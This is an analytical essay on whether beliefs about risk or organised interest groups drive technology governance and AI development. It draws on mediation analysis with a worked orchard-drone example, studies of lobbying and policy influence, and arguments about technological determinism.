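# Ideas and Interest Groups as Causes of Technology Governance and AI Development

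## What it means for an idea to cause a technological outcome

Technology governance is the body of laws, standards, company rules and informal norms that shape which technologies people build and how they use them. Political scientists, sociologists and economists have long disagreed about what changes it. Some emphasize ideas, such as the belief that a chemical is poisonous or that a new weapon will make a country safer. Others emphasize groups with something to gain or lose, such as manufacturers, unions, professions, armed forces and campaigners. The disagreement now extends to artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers, officials and executives believe that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could do catastrophic harm, and the companies that build it have very large sums at stake. This raises a causal question that needs to be stated carefully: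 can that belief change what the companies build, or what governments allow, if no powerful group takes it up?

An idea is a belief about how the world works, what is right or what a policy would do, which a person could adopt or drop. Political scientists often use a looser definition. *How ideas matter in public policy*, Swinkels's review of 71 articles, starts from Béland and Cox's definition of ideas as "beliefs held by individuals or adopted by institutions that influence their actions and attitudes". That definition assumes that ideas have influence, while the one used here allows that an idea may change nothing. One kind of idea is a risk belief, the belief that a technology is likely enough to cause serious harm to justify restricting or slowing it.

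An interest is what a person or organisation stands to gain or lose from an outcome, chiefly in money, power or security. If the term covered anything a person wants, an official who blocks a technology because he thinks it is immoral would also be acting out of interest, and no case could count against the view that interests explain everything. An interest group is an organised body that presses decision-makers for outcomes its members or funders want. A carrier is an influential group that takes up an idea and presses for it.

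### Four positions, and one that fits none of them

On one view, an idea causes an outcome when people in a position to decide come to believe it and decide differently, with no group behind them. The economist John Maynard Keynes came close to this view at the end of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), where he wrote that people vastly exaggerate the power of vested interests compared with "the gradual encroachment of ideas". He thought that few people take up new theories of economics or politics after the age of twenty-five or thirty, so civil servants and politicians apply what they learned when young. He offered no evidence for the comparison, and a few lines earlier he had declined to say whether his own proposals would thwart stronger interests than they would serve. A lag of a generation would also make it hard to influence a technology that companies build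 and sell within a few years.

Clear cases of ideas acting alone are hard to find. Campbell (2002), in *Ideas, Politics, and Public Policy*, reviews one candidate, the sociologist John Skrentny's study of affirmative action in the United States. Lawmakers who were mostly white men granted preferences to minorities and women, although most of the public favoured colour-blind policies. Skrentny argued that audiences at home and abroad saw the continued repression of minorities as illegitimate, and that lawmakers were acutely sensitive to this during the Cold War. Campbell counts this as belief overriding self-interest. However, the case does not separate the effect of belief from that of interests and organised groups, because a government worried about its Cold War standing has an interest in security, and civil rights organisations were pressing it hard at the time.

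A second view holds that ideas act only through influential groups. Karl Marx wrote in 1843–44, in an introduction to his critique of Hegel's philosophy of law, that theory becomes "a material force as soon as it has gripped the masses". He added that a people takes up a theory only so far as it meets their needs. He therefore looked for a class whose circumstances would make it receptive to German philosophy, and chose the proletariat. Someone who reasons the same way about a dangerous technology would ask which group it threatens, and would expect arguments about the danger to have little effect until that group had heard them.

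A third view holds that interests cause outcomes and ideas merely justify them. Its classic text is the preface to Marx's *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), which treats law and politics as a superstructure built on the economic structure of society. Marx argues that one cannot judge a period by its own consciousness, any more than one judges a man by what he thinks of himself. If he is right, a safety argument in a parliamentary debate may show which side the speaker was on, but it cannot explain why that side won.

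The preface also contains a precursor of the fourth view, that technology follows a course which neither ideas nor groups change. In its account, the productive forces develop until existing property relations restrain them, and eventually the law changes. Because this claim concerns whole eras and productive forces in general, it does little to explain whether a particular drug or reactor gets developed in a particular decade, which is what most governance disputes are about.

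Max Weber's remark about switchmen, the railway workers who move the points, fits none of the four. In *The Social Psychology of the World Religions* he concedes that material and "ideal" interests directly govern what people do, but adds that the images of the world that ideas create have very often, "like switchmen, determined the tracks along which action has been pushed". His example is the wish for redemption, which people in many societies have shared. What they wanted to be redeemed from, and for, depended on how they pictured the world. A believer might hope for a Messianic kingdom on earth or for release from the cycle of rebirths, and would live accordingly. Weber also called social strata the "carriers" of ways of life, but denied that a religious promise necessarily expresses a class interest.

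Weber's picture applies easily to technology. A minister who wants above all to avoid blame will delay a new machine if she believes it is dangerous, and speed it up if she believes the danger is falling behind a rival country. Her interest is the same in both cases, and only her belief differs. According to Campbell, the older debate assumed that either ideas or interests shaped policy, but not both, while newer research allows that the two interact and that ideas may shape what actors think their interests are. The economist Dani Rodrik has since modeled this last possibility formally.

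### The law, the developers and the technology

People who argue about whether an idea made a difference often have different outcomes in mind. Suppose a company develops a drone that sprays a new fungicide over orchards, and some people come to believe the spray causes lung disease.

The belief might change the law, meaning what legislatures and regulators require. In *The Causal Effects of Ideas on Policies*, Yee (1996) separates policy into the stages of preference, choice, enactment and implementation, and an idea could change what officials would like to do without changing what the legislature enacts. The belief might instead change what developers do, such as whether the drone's maker tests the spray for longer, withholds it or sells it anyway. Or it might change the technology itself, meaning how fast spraying drones improve and which kinds get built, across all developers and countries.

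Any of these outcomes can occur without the others. A legislature might ban the drone, only for its maker to sell it across the border, where rivals keep improving it. The maker might withdraw the drone out of fear, even though no law is planned. Or engineers might drop the spray because it costs too much, years after which a ban arrives when nobody sells it anymore. Weapons are a real example. Campbell cites work by Price and Tannenwald on why countries that have nuclear or chemical weapons generally don't use them in combat, even when they have no retaliation to fear. Price and Tannenwald attribute this to a norm against use, which operates even while countries keep the weapons in their arsenals. Evidence that fear of a technology led to a law is therefore not enough to show that the fear slowed the technology, and a causal claim has to specify which outcome it is about.

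### The effects in notation

Let b be 1 if people hold the risk belief and 0 if they do not. Let G(b) be the resulting group support for restriction, and let Y(b, g) be the outcome when the belief is b and group support is g. These definitions come from mediation analysis, the part of statistics that estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate step. James Robins and Sander Greenland proposed them in 1992, and Pearl (2001) developed them further.

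- Total effect: Y(1, G(1)) − Y(0, G(0))
- Direct effect: Y(1, G(0)) − Y(0, G(0))
- Effect through groups: Y(1, G(1)) − Y(1, G(0))

The total effect of a belief is the difference between the world with it and the world without it. The direct effect is the change that occurs when people hold the belief but every group behaves as it would have without it. The rest is the effect through groups, which occurs when the belief gains a group's support or alters what a group wants. American discrimination law uses a similar comparison. A court opinion quoted in *Direct and Indirect Effects* compares an employee's treatment with that of an employee of a different race, where "everything else had been the same".

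Suppose a legislature of 100 members votes on banning the orchard drone, and the ban needs 51 votes. The group is a farmworkers' union, which would campaign for the ban if its members believed the spray was harmful and stay silent if nobody believed it. The votes for the ban would be as follows.

| | Union silent | Union campaigning |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody holds the belief | 30 | 42 |
| People hold the belief | 38 | 56 |

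The total effect of the belief is 56 − 30 = 26 votes. Of these, 38 − 30 = 8 are the direct effect, from members who find the medical evidence convincing without prompting, and the other 56 − 38 = 18 come through the union.

The two parts add up to the total only because the union's effect is measured in the world where people hold the belief. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that one can equally well define the indirect effect with the treatment, here the belief, absent, but then the parts no longer add up to the total. In the example, the union's campaign adds only 42 − 30 = 12 votes when nobody believes the spray is harmful, and 8 + 12 = 20, which is 6 votes short of the total. Those 6 votes belong to members who support the ban only if they both believe the health claim and hear from the union.

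The problem is sharper if Y is the law instead of the vote count, because the ban passes only in the bottom right-hand cell, where both the belief and the campaign are present. By the definitions above, the belief has zero direct effect on the law, since the ban fails with 38 votes without the campaign, and the whole effect runs through the union. But the ban also fails with 42 votes when there is a campaign without the belief, so one could also credit the belief with passing it. When a law needs both, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between the idea and the group. The definitions here assign it to the group by convention, so an idea reported to have "no direct effect" may still have been necessary for the law to pass.

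The 38 votes also raise a practical difficulty, because they come from a hypothetical case in which the belief spreads but the union acts as though it had not, and nobody can observe that case. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2019) illustrates the problem with a college preparation course that may work partly by raising students' self-awareness. To isolate that part, a researcher would have to compare the course with a version that left self-awareness untouched, which doesn't exist. A trial can at least compare many students who took the course with many who did not, whereas a country that debates a technology once provides only one of the outcomes needed for a comparison.

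Counting how often beliefs and outcomes move together does not solve this problem. Yee describes a study by Page and Shapiro in which American policy shifted in line with changes in public opinion in 66 per cent of cases, and opinion usually moved first. He objects that a correlation cannot establish causation, because some other factor may drive both. For example, if the spray killed a dozen orchard workers in one afternoon, the deaths would spread the belief, rouse the union and embarrass the legislature. This is one reason researchers use process tracing, which tests a causal claim within one case by checking for the intermediate steps the claim implies.

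### Recruiting a group, needing one, and using an idea as cover

If the medical evidence on its own convinced no legislator, the 38 in the table would become 30, and the direct effect would be zero in votes as well as in law. The belief would still be a cause of the ban, because without it the union would not press for the ban, 26 votes would be lost and the ban would fail. When a group takes up a cause because of an idea, the group's influence is part of how the idea affects the outcome. In such cases, the claim that ideas matter only once influential groups take them up does not show that ideas do not matter, though people sometimes use it that way.

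The belief can also serve merely as cover. Suppose a maker of tractor-mounted sprayers is losing customers to the drone and wants it banned. The firm would campaign for the ban whatever anyone believed about lung disease, and it has already secured 56 votes by reminding members of the jobs in their districts. It talks about lung disease because that sounds better than talking about market share. The vote is 56 with or without the belief, so G(1) equals G(0) and the total effect of the belief is zero, even if every speech in the debate mentions it.

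An idea caused an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it, whether or not the firm using the idea believed it. If jobs alone would have brought in 42 votes and the health claim brought in the other 14, then the health claim changed the law, even though the firm used it cynically. This counts as a direct effect because no group's support for the ban changed. About a fifth of the articles in Swinkels's review treat ideas as something politicians or firms use strategically, but showing such use does not establish whether the idea affected the outcome. Campbell complains that studies of "frames", the terms in which politicians present a policy to make it acceptable, often claim that the right frame was essential without comparing it to any other.

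A belief can need an existing group to produce a ban without recruiting that group. In a country where a group is campaigning against the drone for its own reasons, the belief adds 56 − 42 = 14 votes and produces a ban. Where no group is campaigning, it adds 8 votes and produces no ban. The belief recruits nobody in either country. The 2018 chapter *Graphical models for mediation analysis* calls each of these gains a controlled direct effect, meaning the difference that changing the treatment makes while the intermediate variable stays fixed at a chosen level.

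The claim that ideas matter only when groups back them could mean that beliefs win groups over, or that beliefs succeed only where a group already wants the same outcome. If beliefs win groups over, a group's support should grow after its members adopt the belief. If beliefs need an existing group, the same belief should succeed where a group was already pressing for the outcome and fail elsewhere, and the group's position should hardly change. A campaigner who accepted the first reading would try to persuade a union, while one who accepted the second would choose a country where the union is already angry.

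Sometimes interests shape beliefs, as when an interest group pays to spread one. Yee discusses a similar case among states, in which officials in weaker countries absorb a dominant power's beliefs and then pursue the policies it favours. He objects to analysts who attribute this result to the process of socialisation and give the beliefs themselves no causal role. The notation partly supports him, because a belief is a cause if the outcome would change without it, whoever paid to spread it. But the payer's interest is then an earlier cause, and a full account of the policy's origin has to include it.

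### Persuading one powerful person

Now suppose the agriculture minister can ban the drone with a signature, and a lung specialist persuades her to do so over dinner. The idea arguably acted by itself, since it needed no campaign or lobby. But the same conversation with a postman would have changed nothing, so a sceptic can fairly say that the minister's power caused the ban. Keynes's "madmen in authority", who distil their frenzy from "some academic scribbler of a few years back", raise the same doubt, since the scribbler needed somebody in authority.

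The minister's ban is a direct effect under the definitions above, because one official is not an interest group and no group's support changed. Her office, like the existing campaign in the last example, was something the belief needed but did not create. If her office counted as group support, every direct effect would be zero by definition, because a belief always needs somebody able to act on it. Under this classification, however, a direct effect may depend heavily on who happens to hold power, so an idea's success with one minister is weak evidence of how it would fare under the next.

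Whether an idea affects an outcome directly or through a group depends on what the persuaded person does. If a company founder comes to fear his own product and orders his engineers to hold it back, the idea directly affects developers' conduct. If he then sends the firm's lobbyists to ask for a law, any effect on the law runs through a group, because the firm now presses for something it did not press for before. The same is true when a rich donor pays for a campaign. A harder case is a minister who bans a drone because she expects a union to campaign on the claim that it harms health. Her decision counts as an effect through groups even if the union never campaigns, because without belief in that claim she would have had no campaign to fear.

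## How organised interests shape technology policy

A legislature can pass a law that costs the public more than its beneficiaries gain, even when every member knows the figures. The economist Mancur Olson explained how in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose ten manufacturers want a technical standard that would keep a cheaper rival machine off the market. The standard is worth $100 million to each manufacturer, or $1 billion in total, but it costs 100 million customers $20 each, or $2 billion in total.

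Suppose also that a campaign on either side costs $50 million, and that every dollar buys an equal share of the chance of winning. A firm that pays a tenth of the manufacturers' campaign spends $5 million and improves its side's chances by ten percentage points, which is worth $10 million to it. It would still profit even if it paid for the whole campaign alone. A customer's equal share of the opposing campaign is only 50 cents, which is 2.5% of her $20, compared with 5% of the firm's $100 million. But her 50 cents improves her side's chances by one part in 100 million, worth a fifty-thousandth of a cent to her. If the other customers pay, she keeps her $20 anyway, and if they don't, she has wasted 50 cents. So the customers, who have twice as much at stake, never run a campaign, which is known as the free-rider problem. Firms can free ride too, but ten firms can easily see which of them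 hasn't paid.

The customers in the example already know exactly what the standard costs them, so telling them again would change nothing. In practice, most would not know, because finding out about a $20 loss can take more than $20 worth of effort.

The political scientist David Truman had been more hopeful, arguing that officials have to heed "potential groups", which would form if government seriously harmed their interests. Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), point out that on Olson's reasoning those groups may never form, so officials who understand the problem may feel free to ignore much of the population. Olson allowed for exceptions, such as a union that makes everyone in a workplace pay dues, or a professional body that attracts members with cheap insurance and also lobbies.

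### What firms get from government

George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A government can keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or fix prices for an industry that cannot do these things itself. Politicians need votes and money, which an organised industry can supply. Stigler therefore expected industries to seek regulation and to get rules that mainly benefit them, including some that look like burdens.

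In one test, Stigler found that interest groups helped to explain the weight limits American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Limits were higher in states where farmers owned many trucks, and in states where railways carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. Road quality also helped to explain the limits, which were higher where the roads were better, as one would expect if officials were simply trying to protect the roads.

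Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977) describes a kind of power that requires no lobbying. Governments that preside over unemployment tend to lose office, and in a market economy firms decide where to build and whom to hire. Officials cannot order a company to invest, so they have to offer conditions that encourage it to. Suppose the maker of the orchard drone employs 3,000 people in a poor region. The agriculture minister may drop a planned ban before the firm says anything, because she can guess that the factory would cut jobs or close. The free-rider problem does not arise, since each firm only has to make its own investment decisions.

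This power depends on what officials believe. The minister will give way if she thinks the factory would close, whether or not it would. It is also weaker for firms that cannot move, such as mining companies, which have to stay where the ore is.

### Who gets the policies they want

Gilens and Page tried to measure how much influence citizens and organised groups have. They used 1,779 questions in which pollsters, between 1981 and 2002, asked Americans whether they favoured a proposed change in federal policy. Gilens estimated support among people on the median income and among people at the 90th percentile, whose households received about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. He and his assistants also recorded the positions of ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying and of the groups on *Fortune* magazine's lists of powerful lobbies. They used logarithms of the number of groups on each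 side, so that each additional group on a side counted for less than the one before. They then checked whether the government had adopted each change within four years.

| Whose support | Estimate when considered alone | Estimate when all three are considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Organised groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Support from average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups is each associated with adoption when considered separately. When all three are in the same regression, the estimate for average citizens becomes indistinguishable from zero. Gilens and Page convert the coefficients into probabilities, which are easier to interpret. A proposal has a 16 per cent chance of adoption when five powerful groups are strongly opposed and none are in favour, and a 47 per cent chance when groups are strongly in favour.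 The chance rises from 18 per cent when a fifth of affluent citizens support a proposal to 45 per cent when four fifths do. It stays at around 30 per cent regardless of how many average citizens support the proposal.

Business groups had nearly twice the estimated influence of mass-membership groups (0.43 against 0.24). However, a single business group had about as much influence as a single membership group. Business had more influence overall mainly because about twice as many of its groups were active on each issue, which fits Olson's argument about which interests organise.

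Critics have mostly attacked the comparison between average and affluent citizens. The two groups usually want the same things. Gilens and Page put the correlation between their preferences at 0.78 after correcting for measurement error, while Enns gives 0.94 in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026). The closer their preferences are, the harder it is to tell which group officials respond to. Enns had argued earlier, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), that policy ends up about where it would if officials represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that the match was not close enough to satisfy middle-income Americans. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that even when the two groups disagree, policy matches the preferences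 of ordinary Americans almost as often as those of the affluent.

Enns has more recently criticised Gilens for looking, in related work, only at policies on which rich and poor differ by more than ten percentage points. A reader commenting on a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”* (2026), explains the problem with an example. Suppose 30 per cent of the poor and 70 per cent of the rich favour one policy, while 70 per cent of the poor and 30 per cent of the rich favour another. If officials weigh both groups equally, the two policies are equally likely to be adopted. Someone who looked only at these two policies would see that raising support among the poor from 30 to 70 per cent did not change the chance of adoption, and would wrongly conclude that officials ignore the poor.

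Gelman accepted the statistical point but doubted that it changed the political conclusion much. Enns himself finds that, at a given level of support, a policy is more likely to become law if the affluent like it more than the poor do. He denies that this gives the affluent an advantage, because it can mean that a policy becomes law even though most of them oppose it. The two agree that the data cannot measure the influence of the very rich, because a household at the 90th percentile has an income closer to that of two schoolteachers than to a billionaire's.

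The estimate for organised groups has held up better in this debate, mainly because the critics were disputing something else. Enns finds that public opinion still predicts policy after he accounts for the positions of business and membership groups, so organised groups probably share influence with the public. The estimate for groups may also be too high, because groups may prefer to join disputes they expect to win, and a scandal could turn groups and officials against a product at the same time. The three predictors together explain only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes, so chance, poor measurement and beliefs may account for some of the rest.

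### Money and lobbying success

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues asked Washington lobbyists to name the most recent federal issue they had worked on. They followed the resulting 98 issues, many of them obscure, for about four years. Policy did not change at all on 58 of them.

The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52 per cent of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions got its way on 47 per cent. These rates are lower than we would expect if money bought policy. According to the publisher's description of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than five per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

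One reason is that when a well-funded side pushes for change, another well-funded side usually turns up to stop it. Sides also combine different kinds of groups. Telephone companies that wanted to abolish a 3 per cent tax on calls, for example, recruited consumer groups, who agreed with them and made the campaign look less self-interested. One side had a large advantage in resources on only 19 of the 98 issues. That side succeeded on six of the seven issues where it defended existing policy, and on five of the twelve where it wanted change. Existing policy also reflects earlier lobbying, as Baumgartner and colleagues point out, so an industry that won decades ago may now need only to prevent change.

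These results are compatible with those of Gilens and Page, who estimate the largest effects when powerful groups line up on one side of a proposal. Most of the issues that lobbyists work on are more evenly contested.

Baumgartner and colleagues also found that the president's administration mattered more than the wealthiest groups. In their statistical model, defenders of existing policy had an 88 per cent chance of keeping it for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 per cent chance when it was. One dispute was over a proposal to let manufacturers make generic AIDS drugs for Africa without paying the patent holders. The drug companies opposing it had more resources than its supporters, and Congress dropped the proposal, but President Clinton adopted it by executive order.

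### Old industries against new machines

New technologies often take business from the makers of old ones, who then have a reason to ask for protection. Comin and Hobijn (2005), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, modeled when such a request succeeds. The maker of an old technology can pay a legislature to burden a new one with regulation that raises its cost. Let d be how many times as much output the new technology yields from the same input, a the cost of producing either technology, and t the cost that regulation adds. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how strongly output responds to extra input. Buyers choose the new technology despite the regulation if

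d × (a / (a + t))^α ≥ 1.

If regulation doubles the cost and α is one half, buyers switch anyway once d reaches about 1.41. Lobbying against a technology that good would be a waste of money. Below that level, the old industry may find it worth paying the legislature's price, which is

2b(1 − β) + S.

Here b is the value of a period in office, β is in effect the chance of staying in office after passing the regulation, and S is the cost of getting it past the courts and other institutions. The 2 is there because two periods remain. Suppose a period in office is worth $10 million, S is $1 million and the old industry would earn $8 million from the delay. A ruler with an 80 per cent chance of staying in power would want 2 × 10 × 0.2 + 1 = $5 million, and the industry would pay. An elected government with a 50 per cent chance would want $11 million, which is more than the industry would earn,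 so the new technology would spread without delay. Nobody in the model is mistaken about the technology, and the ruler blocks it for money despite knowing that it is better.

The model implies that weak courts and undemocratic government should mainly hold back technologies that have a close rival, such as railways in a country with canals. They should have less effect on technologies without a close rival. Comin and Hobijn found this pattern in data on 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries. They also describe barriers to railways in nineteenth-century China and to telephones in Japan under the military government of 1932–45.

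The pattern is good evidence that something specific to replacing an older technology matters, because if dictatorships were just generally poor or badly run, that would hold back both kinds of technology. But Comin and Hobijn did not measure lobbying directly. A ruler who feared riots by displaced workers might block the same technologies even if no interest group had paid him. The model also assumes that barriers only delay a new technology, which Comin and Hobijn think is what usually happens, so it helps explain when a technology spreads more than whether it does.

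Workers can lose from new machines too. The Luddites, who broke machines in Britain from 1811 to 1816, had little success in stopping their use. Stocking-makers in Nottinghamshire smashed knitting frames, often those of employers who had cut wages or made shoddy goods. In Yorkshire, skilled finishers of woollen cloth attacked machines that did their work, and in Lancashire crowds attacked power looms. These men had more at stake than Olson's customers and belonged to local trades whose members knew one another, so they managed to organise in secret.

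The cloth finishers also tried to get magistrates to enforce a Tudor statute against the gig mill, a machine for raising the nap on cloth, but Parliament repealed the old woollen laws in 1809. In 1812 it made frame-breaking punishable by death. The historian Eric Hobsbawm put the number of troops deployed against the Luddites at 12,000, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Most of the workers had no vote, and they could not match what the manufacturers offered ministers. Even a well-organised group with a strong and sincere interest can lose if it has no power over the people who make the decisions.

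### A new industry as a political force

In Comin and Hobijn's model, the old technology has the political advantage. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, considers what happens when the new industry gains that advantage. He argues that nobody yet knows the best rules for AI, and that people mostly discover a technology's harms by using it. Policymakers therefore learn faster if the industry grows faster. But growth also gives the industry more political power, and by the time policymakers know which rules they want, they may no longer be able to impose them. Callander describes this as a race between policymakers and the rise of an interest group.

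Market power does not automatically become political power. Callander lists four things that help an industry deliver votes: many people who depend on it for work, public sympathy, money, and supporters who live where the electoral system makes their votes count. A very profitable company with few employees in one city may therefore have less political power than its profits suggest. He cites the cryptocurrency industry as an example of how quickly money can become political, and describes it as the largest political contributor in the 2024 United States election cycle.

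The same process can affect the technology itself. The first successful companies are also the first to gain influence over government, and they can lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach. Suppose a law required every AI developer to pass safety tests that only make sense for language models. A company with a different design would struggle to pass, however safe its product was. Callander argues that later entrants will foresee this and copy the established approach, so other approaches may go unexplored. This could happen even if engineers thought another approach was better.

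Callander makes this argument without equations or data, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. Baumgartner and colleagues found that powerful lobbies usually attract powerful opponents, which is one reason for caution. Callander's own proposals also rely on counterweights to powerful firms. He suggests giving authority to an independent agency early, or structuring the industry so that money, jobs and public sympathy do not all accumulate in the same firms. AI companies that disagreed with one another would also have reason to tell officials what they know about the technology. If he is right about the race, a well-founded fear of AI would be most likely to change the law early on, when the evidence for it is weakest.

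### What interests leave unexplained

Olson's theory does not fully explain the groups that do exist. Citizens' groups were the largest category of major participants in the study by Baumgartner and colleagues, making up 329 of 1,244 organisations. Some may offer benefits only to members, as Olson would expect. But many people pay to support a campaign from which they gain no more than anyone else, and the simplest explanation is that they believe in it.

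The membership groups in Gilens and Page's data include campaigners for and against abortion, who campaign because of what they think is right. When such a group influences a law, ideas affect policy through the group. The coefficient for membership groups therefore mixes the influence of ideas with that of material interests, so evidence that organised groups matter does not by itself show that material interests do.

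People's economic position does not determine what they want from government. Gilens and Page were surprised to find no association between the preferences of affluent citizens and the positions of business groups. Affluent people tended to want less government spending on almost everything, while businesses lobbied for spending they would profit from. Gilens and Page suggest that the affluent may have been following broader ideological views.

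Interests can also stay the same while policy changes. In 1997 a lawyer at the United States Department of the Interior ruled that a mining company could have only one ore-processing site for each claim, and a few years later President George W. Bush's appointees reversed the ruling. The aims of the mining industry and of environmentalists had not changed. Interests could still explain the reversal, because a new president may owe his office to different supporters, but the explanation would need to cover what those supporters wanted and whether the appointees were acting for them.

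Evidence sometimes determines which groups end up on the same side. When the Environmental Protection Agency was considering cuts in the sulphur content of petrol, a new report showed that this would reduce harmful emissions far more than alternatives such as redesigning engines. Car makers and environmentalists both supported the cuts, and oil refiners found it hard to argue against them. Car makers had an obvious interest in a solution that refiners would pay for, but their case would have been much weaker if the report had found that redesigning engines worked better.

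The interest account is weakest when a group changes its position although its material situation has not changed. Suppose the farmworkers' union supports the orchard drone in spring, because spraying by hand is exhausting, and opposes it in autumn, after a study links the spray to lung disease. The members have the same jobs, wages and employers as before. The study caused the change, even if it is reasonable to say that the members always had an interest in healthy lungs and only learned what it requires. Anyone who used a list of the union's gains and losses drawn up in spring to predict its position in autumn would have been wrong.

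A better reply is to look for a material change that outsiders missed. Perhaps the drone's maker refused to recognise the union over the summer, and the union's leaders used the study as a respectable reason for a decision they had already made. Such explanations are often right, and a researcher can check them by comparing the dates of the dispute, the study and the union's change of position. If the leaders turned against the drone in June and the study came out in August, the study did not change their minds.

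## The claim that economics and physics settle the path of technology

Suppose a farmworkers' union wins a ban on orchard drones. If growers abroad buy the drones and sell cheaper apples, the country may lose its orchards without stopping the technology. Some people conclude from this kind of reasoning that beliefs and lobbying have little effect on which technologies the world ends up with. This view is usually called technological determinism, though scholars of technology mostly use the term as a criticism.

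Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a strong version of this claim in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives will produce roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose, including AI that fully replaces human workers. They compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley", which barriers can delay but not stop. The three founded Mechanize, a startup that develops virtual work environments, according to the launch announcement quoted in Zvi's *You Better Mechanize*. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. They would benefit if readers believed the argument, but that does not make it wrong.

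### Inventions that several people make at once

Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist, because different people have independently invented the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process still used to produce the world's aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Barnett and colleagues' example from AI is GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. They estimate from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia that enough computing power to train it first existed around 2020.

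Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, collects more systematic evidence. In a 1974 survey of 1,718 American academic scientists, 62 per cent said somebody else had anticipated their work at least once. Adam Jaffe examined patent disputes over near-simultaneous inventions. In 45 per cent of them, both parties could prove they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70 per cent within a year. Jaffe's figures do not show how common simultaneous invention is, because a dispute requires two claimants. But many cases leave no record, since researchers often drop a project when they learn someone else has finished it.

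This is good evidence that few inventions depend on any one inventor. If Hall had died in 1885, Héroult would still have found the process. But a widely shared belief can affect all inventors at once. Hall and Héroult could draw on the same published chemistry and had the same metal to sell. Their success shows little about what would have happened if most chemists had thought the process too dangerous to pursue.

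Kelly also describes work by the psychologist Dean Simonton, which suggests how such a belief could delay an invention. Simonton pooled 1,546 cases and counted how many had two independent discoverers, how many had three, and so on. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises when many people each have a small, independent chance of success. If m is the average number of people who would independently make a given discovery within some period, the chance that nobody makes it is

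e^(−m).

Suppose m is 3 over ten years. The chance that nobody makes the discovery in that time is 5 per cent. If two thirds of the researchers leave the field because they fear the result, m falls to 1 and the chance rises to 37 per cent. With the smaller group, the chance takes thirty years to fall to 5 per cent. So a belief that drives away two thirds of the researchers triples the expected wait but does not prevent the discovery, provided the others carry on at the same pace.

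The evidence is weaker still on what form an invention takes and who controls it. Kelly thinks that the electric light bulb was inevitable but that Edison's bulb was not. He cites a list of 23 people who made incandescent bulbs before Edison, with different filaments, wires and bases. He also describes the physicist Spencer Weart's study of a formula needed to calculate the critical mass for a nuclear chain reaction. During the Second World War, six teams in four countries found the formula independently. Four treated it only as theory, two used it in experiments, and one of those two built a bomb. All six knew of the discovery of fission, which German chemists had published in 1939, so it is not very surprising that they reached the same formula. But it mattered a great deal that the United States had the bomb in 1945 and Germany did not.

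### Societies that never met

People who have had no contact provide a better test than scientists who read the same journals, who are bound to have some of the same ideas. Barnett and colleagues use the Aztecs and the Spanish, whose civilisations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés landed in 1519. Both had irrigated fields, rectangular street grids, currency, the concept of zero, monumental stone buildings, a hereditary nobility and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and compare this with the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately but have a similar design.

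Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that societies often converge but do not have to. He gives the example of the Aztecs, who put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. They lacked suitable draught animals, but Drago points out that their porters could have pushed handcarts. He also cites an astronomical computer that Greeks built in the second century BC, which nobody matched until at least the fourteenth century AD, and Roman concrete, which people forgot how to make for nearly two thousand years.

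Neither side has a fair sample, because Barnett and colleagues chose similarities and Drago chose exceptions. A proper test would list technologies in advance and count how many each isolated society had. Even if the result supported the claim, societies could still have acquired the same technology many centuries apart, so it would be of little help to someone deciding what to do about a technology now.

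A stronger argument for determinism is that a technology can become universal even if many societies would never have invented it, because societies that have it may conquer or outcompete those that don't. The Aztecs, for example, had no carts until the Spanish conquered Mexico and brought them.

### The cost of going without

Barnett and colleagues argue that countries can restrain a technology only when they lose little by doing so. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas do much the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues concede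 that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, but they think people cannot forgo it.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who has studied why this might be so, argued in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition forces people to adopt new technology. He was responding to an old saying that technology opens a door but forces nobody through it. Any group can ignore a new technology at first, but if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others eventually have to copy that group or lose resources to it. The technology then spreads even if every group would have preferred a world without it. This could explain changes that left most people worse off. Dafoe's example is the agricultural revolution, after which the health and welfare of the typical person probably declined for thousands of years.

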